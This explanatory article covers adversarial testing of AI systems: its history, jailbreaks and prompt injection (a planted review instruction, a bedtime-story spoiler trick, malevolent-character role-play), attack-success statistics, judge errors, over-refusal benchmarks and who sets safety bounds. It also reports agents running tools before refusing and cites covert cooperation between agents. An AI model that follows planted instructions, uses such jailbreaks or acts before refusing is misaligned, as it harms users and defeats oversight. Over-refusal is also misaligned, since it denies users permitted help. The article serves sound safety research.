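# Adversarial testing of AI systems: how it is used to keep them within intended bounds, and what it cannot guarantee

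## What adversarial testing is and what it is asked to do

Adversarial testing, also called red teaming, means deliberately trying to make an AI system behave in a way its rules forbid. A tester might spend an afternoon trying to talk a customer-service chatbot into insulting a customer, or write a program that sends it half a million questions and collects the rude replies. Someone who asks for a recipe and gets an insult has also found a fault, but this is not red teaming because they were not looking for one. *STAR* (2024) adopts a broader definition from the Frontier Model Forum, a body that AI companies set up. It covers any organised effort to examine an AI system or product for dangerous abilities, harmful answers or threats to infrastructure.

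The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024 and reported that many people use "red teaming" to mean capability testing as well as adversarial testing (CSET, 2025). Capability testing measures what a model can do. For example, a capability test of a chess program measures how well it plays, while an adversarial test tries to get it to make an illegal move.

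### How a language model answers, and where its rules come from

Most of this work concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Because of this random choice, called sampling, the same question can get a different answer each time.

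Developers can turn the randomness down to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token, but in practice the answers still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to the way servers process many users' requests in one batch. The size of the batch depends on traffic and affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because the chip rounds as it goes, a different order can give a slightly different sum, enough to change the choice between two nearly equal tokens. According to *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, Thinking Machines sent 1,000 identical requests to a large open model and got 80 different answers, which matched for the first 102 tokens and then diverged.

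The same input often makes a system break a rule on some attempts and not on others. The probability that it produces a violation on any one attempt is its elicitation probability. If that probability is 1%, a tester who tries the input once will almost certainly see nothing wrong, but if a hundred users each send it once, the chance that at least one of them sees a violation is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

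Suppose a bookshop runs a chatbot and doesn't want it to give away how novels end. That limit is a bound. An answer that names the murderer is a violation, provided the shop has written down what counts as giving the ending away. The shop can use several safeguards. It can train the model on examples of good and bad answers, put an instruction in the text the model reads before every conversation, or run a filter, which is a second program that checks each answer and blocks spoilers. Training and instructions make a spoiler less likely but not impossible, and the filter is often a model too and can make errors.

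A customer who gets the chatbot to reveal the ending anyway, for example by asking for a bedtime story in which the detective explains the case, has found a jailbreak. In prompt injection, by contrast, the user is the victim. Suppose the chatbot reads customer reviews before it recommends a book, and one review includes a line telling any AI that reads it to recommend the reviewer's own novel. The customer gets a bad recommendation because the model treated the reviewer's text as an instruction. The danger is greater with AI agents, which read web pages or e-mails and then act on a user's behalf.

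### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in "red teaming" comes from the Prussian army. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) begins its history of the practice in 1812, when that army adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) and *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) both place the American practice in the 1960s.

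Computer security had its own version of adversarial testing by the early 1970s. The US Air Force wanted to process secret and top-secret material on one machine, with users of different clearances logged in at once, and was considering the Multics operating system. Two Air Force officers, Karger and Schell, attacked Multics and reported in *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974) that it had better security design than its contemporaries but was still not safe for open use. They called a group of expert attackers a "tiger team". By the 1980s, according to Majumdar and colleagues, the National Security Agency was sending red teams against classified systems.

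Adversarial testing of language models came much later, partly prompted by a public failure. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users had provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. The company admitted to a "critical oversight" for that specific attack. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) set out to reduce such oversights by automating the search for harmful replies. One model wrote questions, a chatbot from DeepMind answered them, and a classifier (a smaller model that had learned to recognise offensive text) marked the answers. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive replies. Later that year, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) used human testers in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to make its models misbehave in conversation,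 then published all 38,961 attacks.

Both studies tested models that are long obsolete, but much of the later practice is already recognisable in their work. Within a year of ChatGPT's release that November, the hacker conference DEF CON had hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then, and a US executive order had mentioned red teaming eight times.

Majumdar and colleagues think AI companies have lost part of the military practice of red teaming, which questioned a plan before anyone carried it out. The companies mostly attack a model they have already built. This matters in practice because attacking only the model will miss a fault in the software around it or in the decision to use a model at all.

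### Three jobs and the evidence each needs

Red teaming often has several goals at once. Ganguli and colleagues, for example, wanted to "discover, measure, and attempt to reduce" harmful outputs. Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises, from Microsoft's tests of Bing Chat to the event at DEF CON, and found that their targets ranged from one specific danger to "harmful" behaviour in general. Developers and governments use red teaming to find failures, gather material for correcting them, and support claims that a system is safe, but a test that serves one of these purposes well can be nearly useless for another.

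One violation is enough to establish a failure. The tester needs the transcript, the written rule that the answer broke, and some idea of how often the same input breaks it again. It doesn't matter how the tester found the violation, so it is good to concentrate the search heavily on suspected weak spots. Perez and colleagues note that machine-written tests can be mediocre so long as a few among thousands or millions work. Variety matters more than the quality of each test. Their method found insults, 1,709 replies that repeated passages from the chatbot's training data, and replies that gave a real hospital's telephone number as the chatbot's own.

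Correcting a system takes many examples of failure, in a form that training can use. Ganguli and colleagues designed their experiment to collect them. At every turn, the crowdworker saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one. Those pairs trained a scoring model to tell worse answers from better ones, and the scoring model was then used in two safeguards. In rejection sampling, the system drafts sixteen answers and keeps those with the best scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, further training pushes the model towards answers that score well. Repetition only slows a search for failures, but it damages training material. Some crowdworkers, who were paid by the number of tasks they finished, reused one template and swapped the words. In the study by Perez and colleagues, 78% of the questions from the most successful automated attacker contained one particular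 word. A chatbot that learned only from those questions might well learn to handle that word and little else.

Failures can also suggest repairs that need no new training examples. Perez and colleagues traced one offensive joke to 546 copies in the training data, which developers could delete before training the next model. But someone still has to make the repair, because red teaming, as CSET puts it, "does not improve security, it only attempts to measure it". Majumdar and colleagues say that without a process for tracking, fixing and rechecking what the testers found, the exercise is only for show. Rechecking requires new attacks on the repaired system, because the old transcripts record how it behaved before the repair.

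When a company says its model is fit for release because the red team could not break it, there are no failures to show, so the claim depends entirely on how well the team searched, including who attacked, with what skill and access, for how long, and what they left out. The crowdworker data would be weak support for such a claim. Roughly 50 people produced about 80% of the attacks. Nobody tried to get harmful computer code out of the models, although the training data had included some Python. Ganguli and colleagues also could not tell whether the workers knew enough chemistry to judge a dangerous answer about chemistry. These gaps matter little when the aim is to collect failures, but they would defeat an argument that the models were safe, which the study did not make. CSET observes that people often hear "we will red-team this AI model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe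 afterwards, and Feffer and colleagues warn that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on security theatre.

### Average case and worst case

A measured failure rate depends on where the inputs came from. Write p(x) for the elicitation probability of an input x, and q(x) for the share of all inputs that x makes up. Then

$$\text{average-case rate} = \sum_x q(x)\,p(x), \qquad \text{worst-case rate} = \max_x p(x).$$

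Ordinary users supply inputs roughly according to the distribution q, while an attacker searches for the input that makes the model fail worst. If bad inputs are rare in everyday traffic, a model can have a very low average failure rate and still fail severely in the worst case.

Perez and colleagues showed how much a single chatbot's rate of offensive replies can depend on the questions it is asked. When a language model listed questions one might ask someone, a classifier judged 3.7% of the chatbot's replies offensive. The team then trained the question-writing model with a reward for every offensive reply it provoked, and the rate rose above 40%, though the chatbot had not changed. That figure is an average over the questions this attacker favoured, and at least one of them must provoke offensive replies at least as often as the average. Attack results therefore give a lower bound on the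 worst-case rate, but not an upper bound.

A safeguard can work against a fixed list of test prompts and still fail against people. Anthropic had earlier found that starting a chat with fourteen examples of good conversations made its models noticeably less toxic on such a list. When Ganguli and colleagues had crowdworkers attack the models instead, they found no clear difference between models given the fourteen examples and models with almost no safeguard. They suspect the fixed prompts were less adversarial than people. Rejection sampling lowered the average harm, as did RLHF in the largest model, but many very harmful replies remained. The rejection-sampling models were the hardest to break, apparently in part because they gave evasive answers, which made them less helpful.

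Which figure matters depends on the bound. An average across users is a sensible guide to occasional rudeness, but it is less useful when a single violation could do grave damage, because it mostly describes people who would never have caused one.

### One failure, or none

One violation proves that a weakness exists, but a search that finds no violation does not prove that there is none, however long it ran. CSET makes nearly the same point about red teaming AI systems. In the *ACM Turing Lecture 1972*, Edsger Dijkstra had already called program testing "hopelessly inadequate" for showing the absence of bugs, and recommended proof instead. Karger and Schell wrote two years later that a tiger team can show that vulnerabilities exist but cannot prove that they don't.

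*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes an exception for programs that accept only a finite set of inputs, because a tester can try every one. That is feasible for a function with a few thousand possible inputs, but not for a chatbot. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible twenty-token messages. Since the model samples its answers, even trying every message once would not reveal every answer it could give.

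Ganguli and colleagues encountered this problem when Anthropic's own staff informally tested the models after outsiders had made nearly 39,000 attacks. The staff found a class of successful attack that the published data did not contain, which was to ask the RLHF model to play a malevolent character.

Perez and colleagues argue that attackers appear to have an advantage, because a defender has to cover every attack while an attacker needs only one. They also list advantages that developers have. A developer can run as many tests as its computers allow, while outsiders face limits on how much they can send. It can also inspect the model's internals and training data, and start testing before anyone else has access. These advantages should help a developer find more failures, and find them sooner, but testing still can't prove that none remain.

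A test that finds no failures is still evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases", according to Perez and colleagues. When they searched for leaked home addresses, only one reply contained an address, apparently an invented one, and they concluded that the chatbot was at low risk of giving out real ones. That is reasonable for questions like the ones they generated, and if the inputs are a random sample, testers can also calculate a statistical upper limit on the failure rate. The limit does not cover questions that someone writes in order to extract an address, and it does not automatically apply to the next version of the model. CSET calls a red-teaming result "a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions", and the conditions change whenever the developer updates the model or its safeguards, or different people attack it.

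## Stating the bounds and scoring violations

A red-teaming result means little unless the reader knows which rule the testers applied and what they allowed themselves to do. Developers usually start from a policy, such as "don't help with crime" or "give safe medical information", but two careful people can disagree about whether an answer breaks it. So before testing starts, someone has to turn the policy into a rule that a stranger could apply to a transcript.

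### Writing a rule for a hospital assistant

Suppose a hospital runs an AI assistant that answers patients' questions about their medicines. The hospital forbids the assistant from ever stating a dose above the drug's licensed maximum. That rule sounds precise, because anyone can look up the maximum in the drug's licence.

The first few transcripts would still be hard to score. A licence can give different maximum doses for adults and children, or for a single dose and a whole day. Say a painkiller has an adult maximum of 4 grams a day, and a patient writes that they have just taken 12. The assistant replies that 12 grams is three times the daily maximum and that they need emergency care. The assistant has literally stated a dose above the maximum, but it has also done what the hospital would want.

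A usable criterion settles such cases in advance. The hospital might write:

> An answer is a violation if it suggests that someone could take or give more, per dose or per day, than the product's licence allows for the patient described. If the conversation does not describe the patient, the adult maximum applies. Mentioning a larger amount only to warn against it, or to discuss an overdose that has already happened, is not a violation. The judge reads the whole conversation, but a later correction does not cancel a violation.

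An assistant that recommends 1 gram every four hours breaks the daily limit, because the doses add up to 6 grams a day. Scoring the whole conversation catches the same advice when it is spread over two messages. Scale, a company that red-teams models for AI developers and governments, also scores whole conversations. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) explain in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* that attackers split a job into pieces that each look harmless.

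The sentence about corrections matters most for agents, because they can act before they refuse. In December 2026 Arena, a company that ranks AI models, published a test of 15 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Arena gave them dangerous requests in a sandbox with no network connection. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), in 29.5% of cases the model used a tool before refusing. Scoring only the final message would count all of those runs as passes.

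The hospital's rule is narrower than "safe medical advice". A dose below the maximum can still be wrong for a particular patient, and the accuracy of ordinary answers needs separate tests. The rule also forbids some answers that a specialist would defend, since doctors sometimes prescribe above the licensed maximum on purpose. The hospital has accepted these limitations because the rule is easy to check. But a rule must also be relevant to safety. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that one could define a violation as any answer containing the word "hibiscus", which would be perfectly precise but irrelevant.

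### Saying who the attacker is

The hospital also needs a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they want, what access they have and how many attempts they can make. For example, the attacker might be a patient with an ordinary account who wants the assistant to approve a dose above the maximum. They can type in the chat window, but they can't change the assistant's instructions or inspect the model. They can send up to fifty messages about each drug.

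This leaves out many other attacks. If patients can upload letters from other clinics, a letter could contain a prompt injection. An employee who can edit the assistant's instructions could also be an attacker. The hospital may decide that neither risk matters much, or write a separate threat model for each, but a good result against patients using the chat window is not evidence that the assistant is safe from either.

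The budget can be measured in messages, hours or money. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ranks models by how much money an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably.

### What a success rate estimates

Suppose the hospital's testers report an attack success rate of 6%. That figure accurately describes their own test, but the hospital wants to know how well the assistant will stay within its bounds with patients the testers never met, and 6% is an estimate of that.

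Chouldechova and colleagues set out what has to be fixed before that "something else" has a definite value. The first component is a success criterion $s$, which gives 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, as an ideal expert would apply it. The second is a distribution of goals $D$. A goal here is one forbidden thing the attacker wants, such as an excessive dose of a particular drug for a particular patient. The third is the set of conditions $C$, which covers the attacker's access, methods and number of attempts. If the attacker gets one answer per goal, the true rate is

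$$a = \Pr_{P \sim D}\big[\,s(\text{answer to } P \text{ under } C) = 1\,\big].$$

Testers can't observe $a$. They pick $n$ goals, attack each one, and have a judge $J$ mark the answers, so what they report is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\text{answer to } P_i).$$

The two can differ because the sample of goals is small, and a later calculation can account for that. They can also differ because the goals are wrong or because the judge makes mistakes, and a larger sample doesn't help with either.

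The choice of $D$ alone can change the rate substantially. Suppose attacks on the hospital assistant succeed for 2% of goals about common drugs and 40% of goals about rare ones. If the testers weight drugs by how often patients ask about them, and nine questions in ten concern common drugs, the rate is 5.8%. If they test equal numbers of common and rare drugs, it is 21%. Both figures are correct, but a hospital that switched from one weighting to the other between two versions of its assistant would see the rate change sharply even if the assistant behaved the same.

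Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a clinical trial. Nobody would call a new treatment better because more of its patients survived two years than survived three years on the old one, but they argue that comparisons of this kind are common in red teaming. Scores may not be comparable even when they share a benchmark name. The page for Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, a widely used set of harmful requests, describes a version that sends each request directly and grades the replies with its own classifier. The original HarmBench wraps the requests in 16 attack methods and uses a different classifier, so a model could do well on the first version and badly on the second.

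### Counting repeated attempts

The number of attempts is the condition that most easily changes a result. As with the hundred users earlier, $K$ tries at an input with elicitation probability $p$ produce at least one violation with probability

$$1-(1-p)^K,$$

provided the attempts are independent. With $p = 1\%$ and $K = 392$, that comes to about 98%.

The number 392 comes from a comparison published by Huang and colleagues, who tested their attack on Llama 2 13B Chat, a Meta model from 2023. They reported a success rate of 0.89, against 0.31 for the leading rival. Their method drew 392 answers to each request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge, while the rival got only one answer per request. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the two figures measure different things and can't show which attack is better. A fairer test would have given the rival 392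 attempts at each request as well.

The formula holds for a single request, but not for an average over requests that differ in difficulty. If an assistant always gives way on 20 of 100 requests and never on the other 80, the attack success rate is 20% after one attempt and still 20% after fifty. If a second assistant gives way one time in five on every request, the rate is also 20% after one attempt, but practically 100% after fifty. In general, putting an average $p$ into the formula gives an upper limit on the true rate, because the curve flattens as $p$ rises.

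In Arena's results, the weakest model complied in 44.2% of runs, and it complied at least once in five runs for 68.3% of requests. If every request had been equally likely to succeed, the second figure would have been about 95%, so the model must have refused many requests very consistently. Across all 15 models, 凤凰网 reports that about 15% of single runs produced compliance, while 28.8% of requests did so in at least one of five runs.

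Chouldechova and colleagues found the reverse case when they reran the Llama experiment while varying the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. As the temperature rose, the success rate for a single answer stayed near 0.2, except at the highest temperatures, while the rate for at least one success in 49 tries climbed. Many requests became less likely to work on any one try, but more moved from practically no chance to a small one, and 49 tries are enough to turn a small chance into a success.

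They then tested how much better a sophisticated attack does than simply repeating a request. They took 160 requests from a large comparison of 17 attacks, sent them unmodified to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, and sampled 50 answers to each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of the 17 attacks had reached 88%, under a somewhat different judge, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. Llama 2 is far behind current models, so the 83% doesn't indicate how they would behave. But the result shows that an attack given 50 tries has to beat 50 tries of the unmodified request before its success can be credited to its design.

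Readers also need to know what unit a score counts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, labels its main misuse scores "chance of a break within one attempt". It also gives figures from public contests, in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and 2.8% of attempts broke a model. Only 1,179 people, about 26%, ever broke one. The average participant sent more than 1,200 messages, so almost everyone would have succeeded if each message had had a 2.8% chance. Skill must vary a great deal, or a small group sent most of the messages, so a per-attempt rate from one crowd may not apply to another.

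Testers can also combine the results of several attacks in more than one way. Say the hospital's testers try ten phrasings on each of 100 drugs, each phrasing works on five drugs, and no two phrasings work on the same drug. The best single phrasing works on 5% of the drugs, while at least one phrasing works on 50% of them. Chouldechova and colleagues found published studies using the label "Top-1" for both kinds of figure. They also distinguish attacks tuned on the test requests from attacks tuned on other requests. A phrasing that the testers tuned on these 100 drugs may do worse on the next 100.

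### When the judge is wrong

A judge can miss a violation or flag an acceptable answer. Write TPR, the true positive rate, for the share of real violations that the judge catches, and FPR, the false positive rate, for the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. For one answer per goal, the expected score is

$$E(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\times a + \text{FPR}\times(1-a).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems whose true rate is 0.5. The judge scores 80% of each system's answers correctly, but it gives one system a rate of 0.46 and the other 0.60. The error rates in this table are calculated from those figures.

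| | True rate | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| System B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

System B looks considerably less safe, but only because the judge flags its answers more readily. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not have revealed this. If the testers know both error rates for each system, they can undo the bias with

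$$a = \frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}},$$

which returns 0.5 in both rows. To learn the error rates, someone has to label a sample of each system's answers by hand.

False alarms distort the score most when violations are rare. If the hospital assistant's true violation rate is 1%, and the judge catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers, the expected score is 5.9%, and about 85% of the flagged answers are acceptable. Repeated attempts make the distortion worse. With fifty attempts per goal and a judge that wrongly flags just 1% of answers, a system that never commits a violation would still be scored as failing on about 40% of goals, if the errors are independent. Anyone reporting an "at least one of fifty" figure should have a person reread the answers flagged as violations.

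Judges can also disagree about which system is weaker. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack study in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT was the judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

*What Counts as Attack Success?*, by Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), is a more controlled study of the same problem. They collected 1,040 answers from two Llama models under a single attack and had eight automated judges mark all of them. The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge. The judges were unanimous on 928 answers, nearly all of them clear failures of the attack. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that a human annotator counted as violations.

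The annotator found little difference between the two models, at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. A classifier built for HarmBench put Llama 2 at 4.4% and Llama 3 at 1.9%, partly because it missed fake news and fake reviews that Llama 3 wrote. OpenAI's moderation tool put them at 3.5% and 7.7%. It flagged 34 Llama 3 answers that the annotator did not count, and 32 of those were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The tool checks only the answer, so it can flag a refusal that mentions a bomb. Only the moderation tool's gap remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but a team that used only the classifier or only the moderation tool might well have published the resulting ranking.

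Some of the disagreement came from different criteria rather than error. Wan and colleagues distinguish between whether the model did what the request asked and whether the result could plausibly hurt anyone. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 produced an absurd story about pirates who demanded a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as parody. Which pair was right depends on the criterion, but 23 of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed did not define harm, and only five developed their own definition.

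Their human labels come from one person, who also wrote the guideline, so they are a reference point rather than the truth. The annotator sometimes couldn't tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. The hospital would have the same problem if it asked a software engineer to judge doses. It would do better with a pharmacist, or with a program that looks up the licence and a pharmacist who checks a sample. Wan and colleagues advise researchers to publish the judge's instructions and version, and the score at which an answer counts as harmful. In their experiment, raising that cutoff from 3 to 5 on a five-point scale lowered the success rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

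### Test requests that break no rule

Even a perfect judge can't make a test valid if its requests are harmless. The 160 requests in the comparison of 17 attacks were supposed to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's policy and found that complying with one would be a clear violation, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Many asked whether a model *can* do something, such as write campaign e-mails, so a model could answer "yes, what is the campaign about?" without writing any.

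The 83% figure for plain resampling also comes from these requests, so some of those successes were probably answers to questions that nobody needed to refuse. The point about repeated attempts still holds, but this is another reason not to read the figure as a measure of danger.

The hospital could easily make the same mistake. "What is the highest dose of this drug I can take?" sounds like an attack, but the right answer is the licensed maximum, which is within the bound. A test that counted every reply containing a number as a violation would wrongly penalize this useful answer.

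Comparisons between types of harm have a related weakness, because the requests may not be equally hard. Arena's models complied with 18.9% of fraud requests and 11.6% of cyberattack requests. Arena picked its 735 requests from 180,000 real conversations, so the gap may reflect what people actually ask for. Or the fraud requests may just have been less blatant.

### Scoring refusals as failures

An assistant that answers every question with "please ask your doctor" will never state an excessive dose, so it will get a perfect score on the hospital's violation test, but it will be useless. Refusing a request that the bounds allow is called over-refusal, and testers need a second set of requests to measure it.

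The second set should resemble the first. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes a benchmark that pairs harmless requests that sound dangerous with unsafe ones that look similar. A model that reacts to alarming words will fail on one half or the other. The page marks the benchmark as saturated, which suggests that it no longer separates the better models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page describes a larger collection of about 80,000 requests. A program scores models by searching a sample of their replies for refusal phrases. This method is easy to run and repeatable, but it would count a vague reply with no refusal phrase as an answer.

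For the hospital, a matched pair might be a parent asking for the maximum dose for a six-year-old and a parent asking the assistant to approve twice that amount. Scale writes one topic in four versions to check that a model's caution rises with the risk. Oathout and colleagues count refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. They argue that most people who ask for cybersecurity help are developers, students and defenders, and that an attacker refused by one model can go to another. Their own September 2026 test, which used 1,849 requests for help with cyber misuse, supports the second claim. The most compliant model, which was open-weight, produced violations 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model stayed under 16% and the best two under 1%.

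In December 2026 Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, launched a safety index that combines both kinds of failure. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. The index averages the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusal. A single number is convenient for ranking, but it doesn't show which mistakes a model makes, so a buyer such as a hospital choosing between two assistants would want both rates.

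The index also shows why a score should be reported with its test conditions. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, and open-weight models locally without separate safety filters. This is a sensible threat model, since someone who downloads a model can leave the filters off. But a closed model's score can then include the effect of its filters, while an open-weight model's score reflects the model alone.

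### Grading how bad a violation is

A yes-or-no criterion treats 4.1 grams of the painkiller and 40 grams as the same failure. Testers also need to grade failures so they can decide which to repair first. At Scale, graders score the request before they read the reply, because a dangerous reply makes an innocent question look malicious. They then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. Oathout and colleagues combine the two scores, so the same working network scanner is rated medium if the user wanted to check their own code and critical if the user had named a target.

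Grading a jailbreak takes more criteria than grading a single violation, since one technique may unlock many violations. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. It adds up how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it needs, and how easy it is to discover. The first criterion depends on what existing tools can do, which changes over time. A jailbreak that led a model to find the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour would score zero. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar rating modelled on CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope,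 and how easy*.

### Who sets the bounds

The hospital's bound was easy to set because a medicines regulator had already approved the maximum. Developers set most bounds on AI systems themselves, without an approved limit to start from.

Anthropic described in unusual detail how it did this for the cybersecurity filters on its Claude Fable 5 model. It sorted uses into four groups, from prohibited ones such as ransomware to harmless ones such as debugging. Testing a network by attacking it is ordinary work for security professionals, but Anthropic expected to block it until it could better confirm who was asking. It also added a "safety margin", wider than for earlier models, which blocks some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones slip through. Some of those blocks would count as failures under Scale's scoring, because the two companies give different weight to refusing a defender,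 though they don't disagree about the facts.

It makes sense for developers to write the first version of the bounds, because they see how people use their models and can change a filter in days. Anthropic invited criticism of where it had set its bounds, but it also decides which criticism to accept, and it loses customers when a bound is strict. FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave reports that these developers listen but dispute how severe a finding is and decide alone when to make repairs. Some dispute is to be expected, since testers have an interest in their findings looking serious, but nobody outside the company can settle it.

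One response is to test only for harms that nearly everyone condemns. Artificial Analysis chose harms that its industry partners had identified as most concerning, and left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgement. This avoids most arguments over the score but leaves the contested bounds untested. The partners include Microsoft and NVIDIA, so industry had a large part in deciding what counted as uncontested. The industry's own body, the Frontier Model Forum, has conceded that companies can't settle everything among themselves. It wrote in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that working out acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit "requires inclusive public discourse".

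*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, objects that companies now decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. It would have federal agencies set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires, much as they already do for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. The agencies would publish the levels within six months. Testers would then have a common rule for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The levels would be less help with a hospital chatbot, and they could lag behind the models, as the Log4Shell example suggests.

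Government involvement doesn't guarantee a public rule either. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, August 2026) reported that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models but was not releasing it. Outside testers therefore can't check a model against it.

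## Searching for failures with people and automated attackers

Once a rule and a threat model are written down, testers have to find inputs that break the rule. They can run a fixed list of prompts, hire experts, pay a crowd to attack, or have another model write the attacks. These methods vary widely in price and find different kinds of failure.

### Fixed sets of prompts

A fixed set of questions is the cheapest option. The hospital could write 500 questions about doses and run them overnight on every new version of its assistant, paying only for the answers. Since the questions stay the same, a clear rise in violations points to a change in the assistant. A fixed set is therefore good at catching old failures that an update has brought back.

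Benchmarks are poor at finding new kinds of harm, because someone has to think of a harm before anyone can write prompts to test for it. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, a review of the work of Microsoft's red team, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) point out that benchmarks measure "preexisting notions of harm".

Fixed test sets also become less informative over time. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) note in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* that safety training can bring models to the top of standard benchmarks while people keep finding new jailbreaks, so a good score may give a false sense of security. Zou also criticises static benchmarks in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, but works at Gray Swan, which runs contests that compete with them. Gray Swan keeps its own test items private so that they stay out of training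 data.

### What experts find

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 AI products. Several of the failures that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe lay outside the language model. In one video-processing product, an outdated software component would have let an attacker reach the company's internal systems by uploading a malicious file, a flaw that no list of prompts could have revealed. In another operation, a model that usually refused typed requests for illegal content was much more vulnerable to attacks through its image input, so a text-only test would have made it look far safer than it was.

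Experts can also investigate harms that have no benchmark yet. Microsoft's team tested whether a persuasive model could run scams by connecting one to ordinary speech software and building a working demonstration of an automated voice scam. The team has also posed as users in distress, such as someone who has lost a relative, to see how a chatbot responds. This stretches the definition of red teaming because these users aren't trying to provoke a harmful reply, but an unprovoked harmful reply matters at least as much as a provoked one.

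Some answers need an expert to judge them. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models can recognise hate speech well enough but are less reliable at judging answers about medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, and the team brought in specialists for answers that neither it nor a model could assess. Language and culture raise a similar problem. The team found that the refusals Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models had learned in English carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. But what counts as harmful differs between countries, and translating an English test won't reveal those differences.

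The main drawback of manual testing is the labour it takes. Microsoft had too many products to test entirely by hand, so the team built PyRIT, a free tool that generates variations of a prompt, runs known attacks and scores the replies. It can also repeat an attack many times to estimate how likely it is to produce a failure. Manual testing also exposes testers to a lot of disturbing material. The review by Bullwinkel and colleagues shows what kinds of failure experts can find, but gives no figures for how many failures are found per hour with and without them.

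### Hours to a universal jailbreak

The time experts need to break a safeguard can also be used to measure its strength. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, records how long its red team takes to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that works on most forbidden requests in a domain. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the team had found one in every system it had tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

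The best-known figures come from the team's attacks on two models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. The first model took 10 minutes to break and the second took more than seven hours. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this "a roughly 40-fold improvement". The progress is real, but the expert found and applied a publicly known attack in the first test and had to invent one in the second. Blocking that public attack might have added hours to the first figure without making the model much stronger in other ways.

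Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, calls time "a pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks* and says that whenever defenders improve, the team develops more sophisticated attacks. If the team again needed seven hours a year later, the safeguards might still have become considerably stronger. Expert testers' times also don't indicate how long a beginner would need, which the institute expects to be far longer.

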